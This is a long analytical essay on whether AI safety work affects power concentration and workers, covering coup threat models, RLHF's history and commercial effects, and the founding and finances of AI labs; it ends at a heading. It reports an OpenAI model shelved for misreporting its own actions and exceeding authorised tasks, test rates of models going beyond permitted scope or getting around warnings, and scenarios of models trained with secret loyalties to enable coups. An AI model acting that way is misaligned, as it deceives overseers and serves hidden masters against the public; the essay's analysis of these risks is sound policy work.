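A conventional coup needs soldiers to carry it out and many more people who decide not to resist. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* explains why AI might remove this obstacle. The organisation advises people on how to use their careers to tackle major global problems, and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the article, is also one of Davidson's co-authors, so the two accounts are not independent. She describes three ways in which somebody might gain control of enough military AI to take over a country:

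- **Flawed command structures.** A government trains military AI systems to obey the head of state or another official rather than the law. That official can then order them to carry out a coup.
- **Secret loyalties.** Somebody at an AI company trains a model to serve a particular person or group while appearing to behave normally. If the model helps to build its successors, it can pass on the loyalty until AI systems throughout the government and army share it.
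- **Hacking.** A company or country with much better cyber capabilities breaks into many military systems at once, then disables them or turns them on the government.

All three depend on armies giving AI real military force, which they may be slow to do. But the force might not have to be large, since ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to the article. Plotters can succeed by convincing everyone else that resistance is pointless or that others won't join in, and AI could help them do this too.

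Of these dangers, secret loyalties have the most technical evidence, though it is still limited. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, but so far these objectives have been basic and easy to detect. Detection could become harder if one company's AI were much more advanced than anything its auditors had, or if the company gave the auditors too little access.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on models that companies use internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next-generation system before anybody outside knows what it can do. Without proper oversight, they could use it to gain power for themselves. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, but these summaries might not reveal that only a handful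 of people had access.

A group might also become dominant without a coup, by growing faster than everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth keeps accelerating, a small lead becomes proportionally larger, even when everyone follows the same growth path. Suppose one country is a year ahead of another. If output doubles every year, the leader is always twice as rich. If growth speeds up until output doubles every three months, a year's lead amounts to four doublings, and the leader is 16 times as rich.

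According to 80,000 Hours, a country or company could outgrow the rest of the world only if it started with more than half of global GDP, gave up some gains from trade, and stopped its technology from spreading. No country today accounts for more than a quarter of global GDP, and no company accounts for even 1%. Today's concentration of power is therefore far from the extreme case, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other.

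### Which safeguards would help now

80,000 Hours lists possible safeguards against extreme concentration of power. The last column of the table contains an assessment of what each would do about existing concentration, such as a government's dependence on one AI supplier or a few companies' control of the best models.

| Safeguard | How it could prevent the extreme case | Help with today's concentration |
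|---|---|---|
| Training AI to follow the law | AI systems refuse to take part in an illegal coup | Very little, because most of today's concentration is legal |
| Testing the written rules for AI behaviour | Developers find and close loopholes that would permit help with a power grab | Very little |
| Auditing models for secret loyalties | Auditors find a hidden allegiance before an army or ministry uses the model | Some, if auditors also look for advice biased towards the developer |
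| Better security inside AI companies | Insiders and intruders find it harder to tamper with models | None, and slower spread of technology could favour the leaders |
| Balanced contracts between AI companies and governments | Neither side gains too much influence over the other | Yes, where a government relies heavily on one supplier |
| Wider access to the best models | No group has far better AI than everyone else | Yes, for competitors, researchers and public bodies |
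| Data centres in democracies outside the United States | More countries can run advanced AI | Some, but less if the same companies own them |
| Mandatory transparency | Outsiders can notice preparations for a power grab | Some, if regulators or customers act on the information |
| Stronger whistleblower protection | Employees can expose a plot | Some, if it also covers ordinary abuses of power |
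| AI tools for reasoning and coordination | Citizens can see what is happening and organise against it | Possibly, since unions and campaigners could use them too |

The policies that spread access or limit dependence would also help with present concentration, but the technical safeguards in the first four rows would do little about it. 80,000 Hours considers technical measures such as audits and internal security "quite tractable" and describes the agenda for policies to distribute power as less well defined, so the work that is easiest to start would help least now.

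Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies closer to ordinary economic policy. A progressive tax on AI revenue could fund support for people who lose work and subsidise human jobs in important sectors. That would help now, whether or not gradual disempowerment happens. Requiring human oversight of critical decisions would also protect some people soon. From July 2027, California's SB 947 will require it for some employees facing dismissal. Newsom signed the bill in September 2026 after vetoing an earlier version. Faster and more representative democratic processes would also be useful with or without gradual disempowerment, but a ban on AI systems owning assets would matter only in the more extreme future.

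Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Such figures would not give workers power by themselves, just as measuring time horizons has not. They expect restrictions on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies and countries that ignored them would gain an advantage over those that complied.

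Some safeguards could also make matters worse. 80,000 Hours warns that publicity about power grabs may give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power. Closer government supervision could stop a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. The option to nationalise AI in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has the same problem. Some concentration might even reduce other AI risks, an argument that also comes up in the discussion of restricted access to models.

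### A few dozen people and a few million dollars

80,000 Hours knows of "a few dozen people" at a handful of organisations who work on extreme, AI-driven power concentration, and even fewer who do so full time. It advises most readers to bear the problem in mind rather than work on it directly, partly because badly planned efforts could backfire and because there are hardly any jobs in the field.

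As of September 2025, it knew of only one public round of grants on the subject, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. This was presumably the one described in the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. The institute offered up to $4 million and chose 13 projects, ranging from technical work to investigative journalism. If it spent the full amount, the average grant was about $300,000, enough to pay a few people for a year or two.

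The Future of Life Institute has also announced a $25 million programme of grants for AI existential safety, spread over several years. Its power concentration round was about a sixth of that size. This ratio is only a rough guide to the institute's priorities, because neither figure is its total annual spending on AI safety. A reliable estimate of the share of the field's money that goes to work on power concentration would also have to include grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a much larger funder of AI safety.

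The Future of Life Institute also funds some work on today's concentration of power. Its *2025 Grants* page lists support for "Unmasking AI", an initiative that examines the relationship between big technology companies and governments, among other subjects. If a journalist used such a grant to expose an improper contract, that would be useful even if nobody ever attempted an AI-enabled coup.

But people who don't share the institute's fears fund similar work. Humanity AI, a group of philanthropies whose priorities include democratic institutions, workers' rights and journalism, has awarded more than $18 million in pooled grants, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Investigations of technology companies would therefore probably continue without existential-risk funders, though in somewhat smaller numbers. Research on secret loyalties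 and automated armies, however, grew directly out of worries about very powerful AI and would probably have started years later without them.

### What 272 experts fear

Few researchers work on the problem, but others may still consider it important. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

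The experts chose the three AI risks, from a list of 24, that concerned them most over the next five years, and 23.5% included power centralisation. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. Only one risk, weapons and cyberattacks, was chosen more often, at 26.8%. The rest of the top five were disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous AI capabilities. Inequality and unemployment were not in the top five.

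Experts who knew a particular risk well also estimated how bad it could get by September 2030. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave power centralisation an 18% chance (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carried on as they were.

The study's definition of power centralisation includes unequal distribution of AI's benefits, so the 18% figure covers ordinary inequality as well as extreme political control and is not the chance of an AI dictatorship. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy worldwide, so two experts could give the same number while imagining entirely different events.

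The estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The panel also included people who work on subjects such as ethics and risk management, so the survey is not a poll of the existential-risk field.

The comparison between risks is more informative than the exact percentages. Experts gave a second set of estimates on the assumption that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions:

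| Risk | Catastrophic harm without new precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

With precautions, the estimate for a harmful AI race fell by more than half, but the estimate for power centralisation fell by only about two-fifths. The estimate for inequality and unemployment was still 11% with precautions. The experts mostly gave structural explanations. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often best placed to profit from it.

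Saeri and colleagues conclude that such problems should be handled through competition policy, labour protections and governance rather than by safety teams at AI companies. This supports the sceptical view that making AI systems safer does little by itself for workers or for the distribution of power. It also suggests that existential-risk researchers who want to help with these problems will have to move from technical research to work on those policies. Saeri and colleagues did not examine which policies would be most effective.

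### If power is the target, is this a side benefit?

A sceptic might say that this research shouldn't count in favour of existential-risk work, because its funders paid for it to lower the risk of coups. Someone who cites it as evidence that safety work "also" reduces power concentration has redefined safety work to include it.

The objection is right about the word "also", since preventing a permanent dictatorship is the main aim of this research. Counting these researchers' direct work as a side benefit would be misleading, and so would using it as evidence that laboratory research on alignment helps too. A more reliable AI system might even be more useful to someone planning a coup, who would otherwise have to worry that it would act against him.

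But most of these researchers aim to prevent the extreme case. If a contract clause written to prevent a takeover also stops a health ministry from becoming dependent on one supplier, the ministry's stronger position is a side benefit. Even if no one intended this benefit, it matters to people affected by concentrated power as long as it would not have happened without the clause.

The clearest results of this research so far are papers, funded projects and a better understanding of how a seizure of power might work. These could matter enormously if someone later tries to seize power, but the value of prevention is always hard to observe. The research has not yet measurably changed how much influence workers or citizens have over AI companies.

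### The neglect of ordinary work and wages

Another criticism is that AI safety researchers worry about everyone losing influence in the future while neglecting people who are already losing work. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that the field focuses too narrowly on misuse and existential risk. It cites a study of online freelance work which found that posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% after the release of ChatGPT, and posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared.

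Hazra and colleagues make six recommendations. They want governments to expand unemployment insurance, social safety nets and retraining. They want AI developers to be more open about data and models so that a few large companies do not dominate, and they think creators should receive royalties when companies train AI on their work. They also call for watermarks on AI-generated content, better use of tools to detect it, and a bigger role for workers in lobbying on AI policy. Most of these measures would help people much sooner than an audit for secret loyalties.

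They also answer the view that AI safety should concentrate on catastrophes because the stakes are highest. Their main reply relies on Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, on which falling shared prosperity and unequal access to AI could polarise and destabilise societies, which might eventually lead to a catastrophe. They add that people's estimates of distant risks may be biased or poorly founded. This second reply also weakens the first, since a slow economic decline that ends in catastrophe is itself a distant risk that is hard to estimate. A stronger reason to care about a translator who has lost her clients is that she needs an income now, whether or not a catastrophe follows.

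The charge that existential-risk researchers neglect employment is now only partly fair. *Gradual Disempowerment* puts the loss of human labour at the centre of its argument, and Hazra and colleagues themselves cite it. The Center for AI Safety measures how well AI can do freelance projects. But *Gradual Disempowerment* treats wages mainly as a source of influence, and it discusses how states might change once most people are out of work more than how to help the first people who lose their jobs.

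People in the field can defend this as a division of labour. Governments, universities, unions and charities already employ many people to deal with unemployment and ordinary monopolies, while only a few dozen work on extreme concentration of power. One more researcher will probably make a bigger difference in the smaller group, and someone trained to audit models may have little to offer on unemployment insurance. Hazra and colleagues' recommendation of open models also conflicts with the aim of keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them.

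This is a reasonable defence of how existential-risk researchers spend their time, but accepting it means accepting much of the criticism. If the field leaves wages to others because they are better placed to protect them, workers who need help soon will mostly have to get it from those others. The main exceptions are measures that would both protect workers and reduce existential risk, such as taxes on AI revenue and limits on dependence on a single supplier. Existential-risk researchers and unions have the best reason to campaign together for these measures.

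## A training method built for safety that made AI products useful

Safety researchers' technical work can also affect workers by making AI systems easier to sell. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers worried about uncontrollable AI did much of the work to develop RLHF, which OpenAI then used to build ChatGPT. If this gave employers a useful chatbot earlier, safety research also brought forward whatever job losses such chatbots cause.

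### How people's preferences train a model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text on web pages. This teaches it a great deal, but it may respond to a question by adding three more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which does what users ask:

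1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give each answer a score that predicts what people prefer.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 further prompts and the reward model scored the results. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

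In the second step, the researchers split each ranking into pairs of answers. For each pair, training tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

Here *r* is the score, and σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>) turns a difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot why her parcel is late. One possible answer admits that the chatbot can't see her order and tells her whom to contact, and another invents a delivery date. A contractor prefers the honest answer, but the reward model scores it 0.2 and the invented date 1.2. The difference is −1, so the reward model gives the contractor's choice a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. If training moves the scores to 1.5 and −0.5, the difference becomes 2, the probability rises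 to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

The third step maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first step:

*r*(answer) − β log(*p*<sub>new</sub>/*p*<sub>old</sub>)

The two *p*s are the probabilities that the new and the old model give this answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, the model would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. If β is 0.2 and training has made the honest answer ten times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.46, which lowers the answer's score from 1.5 to 1.04. Now suppose the reward model overrates flattery and gives a gushing answer 2.0. The old model would almost never have written that answer, so the new one has to make it 10,000 times as likely. The penalty is then 1.84, which lowers the score to 0.16, below that of the honest answer.

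### From a simulated backflip to ChatGPT

The modern version of the method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), written by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The paper gives both safety and usefulness as reasons for the work. Its introduction refers to concerns about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values, and says that a way to train systems on goals that are hard to specify could greatly expand what reinforcement learning can do.

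Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked closer to the goal. About an hour of this taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, even though it was unclear how anyone could write a formula for a good one. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, which made the method cheap enough to use on a large scale.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he saw RLHF as a first step toward harder methods, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not evaluate alone. He thought nobody would take those methods seriously until the basic version worked. A team at OpenAI finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019, and InstructGPT followed.

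InstructGPT's results showed how much the method could improve a product. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. On tasks where the answer should have used only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

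These improvements were commercially valuable. Many of the test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and InstructGPT also did better when Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors whether each answer would be appropriate from a customer assistant.

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which combined this kind of training with a stronger underlying model and a free, simple website. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January.

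### Did safety research speed up automation?

RLHF brought automation forward only if it did something for ChatGPT that other available methods could not, and only if companies would otherwise have taken noticeably longer to develop it. Christiano disputes both, arguing that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and that cruder fixes can also do a lot. He adds that as RLHF became more commercially valuable, somebody was more certain to develop it. He attributes ChatGPT's success mostly to its convenient format and to the public's surprise at how good language models had become.

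Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and so accounted for most of the product's success. Earlier chatbots had often failed because they said offensive or controversial things, and he doubted that giving a model examples to imitate could have prevented this as precisely as RLHF did.

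The InstructGPT experiments support Habryka's view on quality. About 73% of the time, contractors preferred InstructGPT to a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate good answers. However, the imitating model also beat GPT-3 and might have been good enough to sell.

Other researchers had already built alternatives that didn't need human rankings. FLAN and T0, published in 2021, are collections of language tasks used to train models to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on each, and their contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly four times out of five. The researchers attribute this partly to the collections' emphasis on tasks that a computer can mark. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A company without RLHF could have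 noticed the same mismatch and paid people to write more suitable examples.

Two later OpenAI models offer a closer comparison. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested modest gains from RLHF, while one commenter found ChatGPT much better at dialogue than the older model. But the models may also have had different training data. Imitating highly rated answers, the supposed substitute for RLHF, also relied on human ratings, so it was hardly independent of earlier work on human feedback.

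Habryka then drew another argument from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose volatile "Sydney" persona was hard to sell. He relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter replied that Sydney repeated itself in ways that some older models without RLHF didn't, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

It is even harder to say how soon somebody else would have developed RLHF. The idea predates 2017. Christiano and colleagues list work on learning from human ratings or rankings going back to 2011 and say their algorithm takes the same basic approach as some of it. Their main contribution was making that approach work with large neural networks, which researchers with no interest in existential risk could presumably have done too.

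Habryka's best evidence for a long delay is that when ChatGPT came out, the only other company he knew of that focused on AI's capabilities and had set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. But Habryka pointed out that Schulman was partly motivated by safety. The people most likely to have invented RLHF anyway were colleagues of those who did, so we can't tell what the industry would have done without them.

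Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either sped up AI or, if others would have developed RLHF anyway, achieved nothing for safety. Christiano replied that doing something sooner still matters, which is true, but it matters for automation too. His position is consistent only if having RLHF early helped safety researchers more than it helped companies. That is plausible, because the researchers were already learning from RLHF in 2017, when language models were too weak for companies to make much money from it.

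Both men eventually gave numerical estimates, which they stressed were guesses. Christiano thought his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days, and that the release of ChatGPT had done so by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had brought it forward by eight to 16 weeks, because it had attracted new investment and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make the method responsible for at least four to eight weeks.

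These estimates concern AI far more capable than today's, so they can't be applied directly to job loss. RLHF does more to make an existing model usable than to make it more intelligent, and an employer needs only a usable model to stop hiring junior staff. RLHF could therefore affect employment more than it affects the arrival of powerful AI.

In the American payroll records, the employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations widened by four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. As a rough estimate, if AI caused all of this and ChatGPT brought it forward by 16 weeks, the June gap would have been about 1.3 points smaller without that shift. A shift of four weeks would account for about 0.3 points. Economists could not detect either difference in the data, but even a few months can matter to a graduate looking for a first job.

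Christiano also argues that if RLHF had been held back, people would have underestimated what AI could do for longer, and the change would have been more abrupt once companies found out. For workers, a few more months in the old labour market might have made up for a faster change afterwards if anyone had used the time to prepare, but before ChatGPT there was little public pressure to do so.

### A model that failed its alignment tests

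If alignment makes AI products easier to sell, poor alignment should keep some of them off the market. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is one test of this. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not release it. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

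The model had also improved in a way employers care about. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task became hard. OpenAI decided this did not make up for the other failures, and many customers would probably have agreed. If an AI bookkeeper works through every invoice but misreports which ones it has paid, someone has to check them all again, which could cost more than the software saves.

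OpenAI already advertises alignment as a reason to hand over more work. Its *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the previous model launched in early September, says customers can "delegate tasks with greater confidence" in the model's judgement. The company had built a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is OpenAI's own test of its own product, but it shows that the company thinks buyers want a model that stays within its permitted scope.

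Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did little to slow automation, however. One day later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that had passed its tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that it nearly matches GPT-6 Astra, the flagship already on sale, in programming, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of the price per token. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives some of the company's figures:

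| OpenAI's tests | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a safety stress test of computer use | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |
| Cost per task in a test of scientific work | not given | $5.47 | $23.80 |

The tests are deliberately difficult, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But the new model was much cheaper than the flagship and better behaved than the model it replaced. For a firm considering automating its paperwork, an 80% price cut probably matters more than a slightly more capable flagship. The employees who do that paperwork were arguably at greater risk of losing their jobs by the end of that week, even though the headlines were about a cancelled release.

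The flagship was not delayed for long either. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. GPT-6.1 Astra had been planned for October, so the delay was between two and a half and seven weeks. The new model costs $8 per million input tokens, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), down from the $10 that Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra* lists for GPT-6 Astra.

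Alignment may not have been the only reason for the delay. OpenAI had paused some of its training after a series of security incidents. Florida's attorney general had also asked a court to stop the company from releasing new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. A company in that position has good reason to be careful with a model that misreports its own actions, whatever its managers believe about existential risk.

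The episode also complicates the claim that alignment research speeds up deployment. OpenAI might have released the model in October if nobody had designed tests that could catch it misreporting its work. Research that detects such faults delays a product until other research repairs them. In this case, detection and repair together took less than two months.

In 2017, few companies had a commercial reason to care about RLHF, but since the Hugging Face break-in, every developer of AI agents has had a strong one to keep its agents from going beyond their instructions. A charity that funds research on this problem today may mostly be saving companies money, because they would soon have done the research themselves. If so, its funding would also have little effect on jobs.

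### The alignment trap

RLHF may also affect who holds power. Some writers on AI safety describe an "alignment trap", in which every advance in making AI obedient strengthens whoever gives the orders. Davidson and his co-authors worry about this in the case of coups, but the trap would also apply to a lawful government or company. It would become much better at getting its way, because its AI systems, unlike employees, would never leak a plan or quietly do a bad job.

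RLHF works equally well whoever ranks the model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with human values in general. A government that had party officials rank the answers could use the same method to train a model that praised the party.

Some who make this argument conclude that researchers should consider keeping alignment methods private, as many already think they should with capabilities research. This could easily backfire, because many alignment researchers work for the leading AI companies, and often only those companies would have the private methods. OpenAI published the details of InstructGPT, which allowed competitors and universities to use them. The success of the 1.3-billion-parameter version also suggested that a developer with modest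 resources could make a useful assistant. Publication narrows the largest companies' lead but doesn't remove it, because they can still apply the same training to larger models.

The usual reply to the alignment trap is that unaligned AI would be worse. If an AI system that nobody could control took over, it would have all the power. Anyone who considers this a serious possibility has reason to continue with alignment research even if it also helps some unpleasant people.

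That reply is strong for future systems but weak for those on sale now, because nobody has shown that a current model could take over a country. If today's models were less obedient, fewer companies and governments would probably rely on them. So for the next few years, alignment research could increase the concentration of power, even if it later prevents something much worse.

Another reply to the argument is that safety projects differ in their effects. A project adds to the danger if it helps people use AI to gain power more than it helps prevent an AI takeover, or if it reassures someone who would otherwise have been too afraid of losing control of the system to build it. An experiment that catches a model deceiving its testers does neither, and may even deter such a person. "AI control", which means monitoring and restricting a model on the assumption that it might disobey, could reassure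 that person a little, but they may well not have been worried enough to stop anyway. Research that makes a model follow its operator's instructions, whatever they are, would help that person most.

RLHF does not have to produce that kind of obedience, because contractors can also give a high rank to an answer that refuses to help rig an election. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, it told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first and left the question of when a model should refuse to later work. The developer decides which answers to reward when it writes the contractors' instructions, and California's SB 53 gives the public no say in that decision.

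## Companies founded to make AI safe, and their promises to share the gains

Three of the companies that write such instructions, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, have founders who feared that AI could end in catastrophe. They built it anyway, and OpenAI and Anthropic are now each worth more than a trillion dollars. How much their success has harmed workers or concentrated power depends partly on who would have built these systems otherwise, and partly on what happens to the money.

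### From fearing AI to building it

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In 2011, Legg told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. Google, already one of the world's largest companies, bought DeepMind in 2014 and gained one of the world's best AI laboratories.

In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. That December, he, Elon Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit without having to earn a return for investors. One of Musk's original aims was to prevent a concentration of power, because he feared that Google would otherwise control the technology.

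Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful and that no laws or norms yet restrained the companies building it. They also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. Anthropic's reasons, given in 2023, were that safety research requires frontier models, which are expensive to build, and that the company can start a "race to the top" among developers only if it is commercially viable.

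On this reasoning, making a lot of money is part of the safety plan. The argument is also convenient, because it justifies the same course for a founder who wants to protect humanity and for one who wants a fortune. One way to tell these founders apart is to look at what they do with the money.

### What the companies have become

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. It had to publish its accounts beforehand, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives the main figures:

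| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | not given |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Its shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, and the IPO made thousands of employees millionaires.

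The seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each of them. Each co-founder's shares were worth about $24 billion at the first day's closing price, though the counts include some stock options and other shares that they don't hold outright.

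OpenAI is still a private company, so its value is less certain. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) takes the $1.25 trillion figure from Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed sources. If the sources are right, OpenAI's value has risen by almost half since March, when it raised money at $852 billion. OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but investors have become more cautious. DeepMind has no market price because Google owns it.

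Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who use its models for programming, but its accounts can't show how many of those customers would otherwise have hired a programmer.

### Would Google have earned the money instead?

Somebody would probably have made a fortune from AI even without these founders. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google and Meta already had the computers, data and money to build chatbots, whether or not anyone there worried about extinction. In that case, most of the profits would have gone to companies that were already enormous.

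OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made the AI industry less concentrated than it would have been under a Google monopoly. A hospital that can choose between three suppliers has more bargaining power than one that must accept Google's terms. To that extent, Musk has achieved his original aim of preventing such a monopoly, although he now runs a competitor, xAI.

But competition between suppliers also makes automation cheaper, which benefits employers, often at the expense of people they might have hired. It may also have brought automation sooner. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how many weeks ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward, but neither thought the effect was zero. The same companies may therefore have reduced Google's power while exposing some workers to job loss sooner.

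The newcomers are also less independent than they appear. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, and Google, Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought more in a $26 billion private sale alongside the public one. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing from partners that include Amazon and Google. So some of what a law firm pays for Claude goes to companies whose dominance Anthropic might otherwise reduce.

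The founders' decision to start a company made a bigger difference to their personal wealth. If the seven had stayed employees, they would have been well paid, but most of the profit from their work would have gone to many shareholders, including pension funds. Instead, they own stakes worth about $165 billion in total. Whether this concentration of wealth lasts depends on their promises to give it away.

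### OpenAI's profit cap

The earliest of these arrangements capped investors' returns. OpenAI found that a non-profit could not raise enough money for computing power, so in 2019 it created a company in which investors could own a stake. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit.

Suppose an early investor put in $10 million and the stake later became worth $3 billion. The investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would receive the other $2 billion. If the stake rose to only $500 million, the investor would keep all of it. The cap was therefore designed for a world in which AI made OpenAI extremely valuable, and in that world most people might also have lost their jobs.

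OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns when it restructured in October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Investors now hold ordinary shares. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, the right to appoint its board, and a claim to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but not to supporting people who lose their jobs.

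Whether the public gained from the exchange depends on how much OpenAI is eventually worth. Imagine that the caps would have limited all investors and employees together to $1 trillion, a number chosen only for illustration. The non-profit's share would then be:

| OpenAI's eventual value | With the cap | With 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | $200 billion | $312 billion |
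| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the public if OpenAI becomes one of the world's largest companies, but much worse if it comes to dominate the economy. The claim to extra shares would narrow the gap in the last row, but probably not by much. OpenAI therefore gave up most of the protection against an extreme concentration of wealth in exchange for a large sum for the public in less extreme cases.

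That sum has grown, although the foundation's percentage will have fallen as OpenAI issued new shares, including those it sold for $122 billion in March 2026. If the foundation has neither bought nor sold shares, it owns perhaps 22% of OpenAI, worth about $275 billion at the latest reported price, or 11 times what it has committed to spend.

Critics doubt that even the new agreement will last. One told Fortune (2026) in June that if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change it. OpenAI has since delayed its public share sale, but investors' doubts about the cost of data centres could explain the delay just as well.

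### The Windfall Clause

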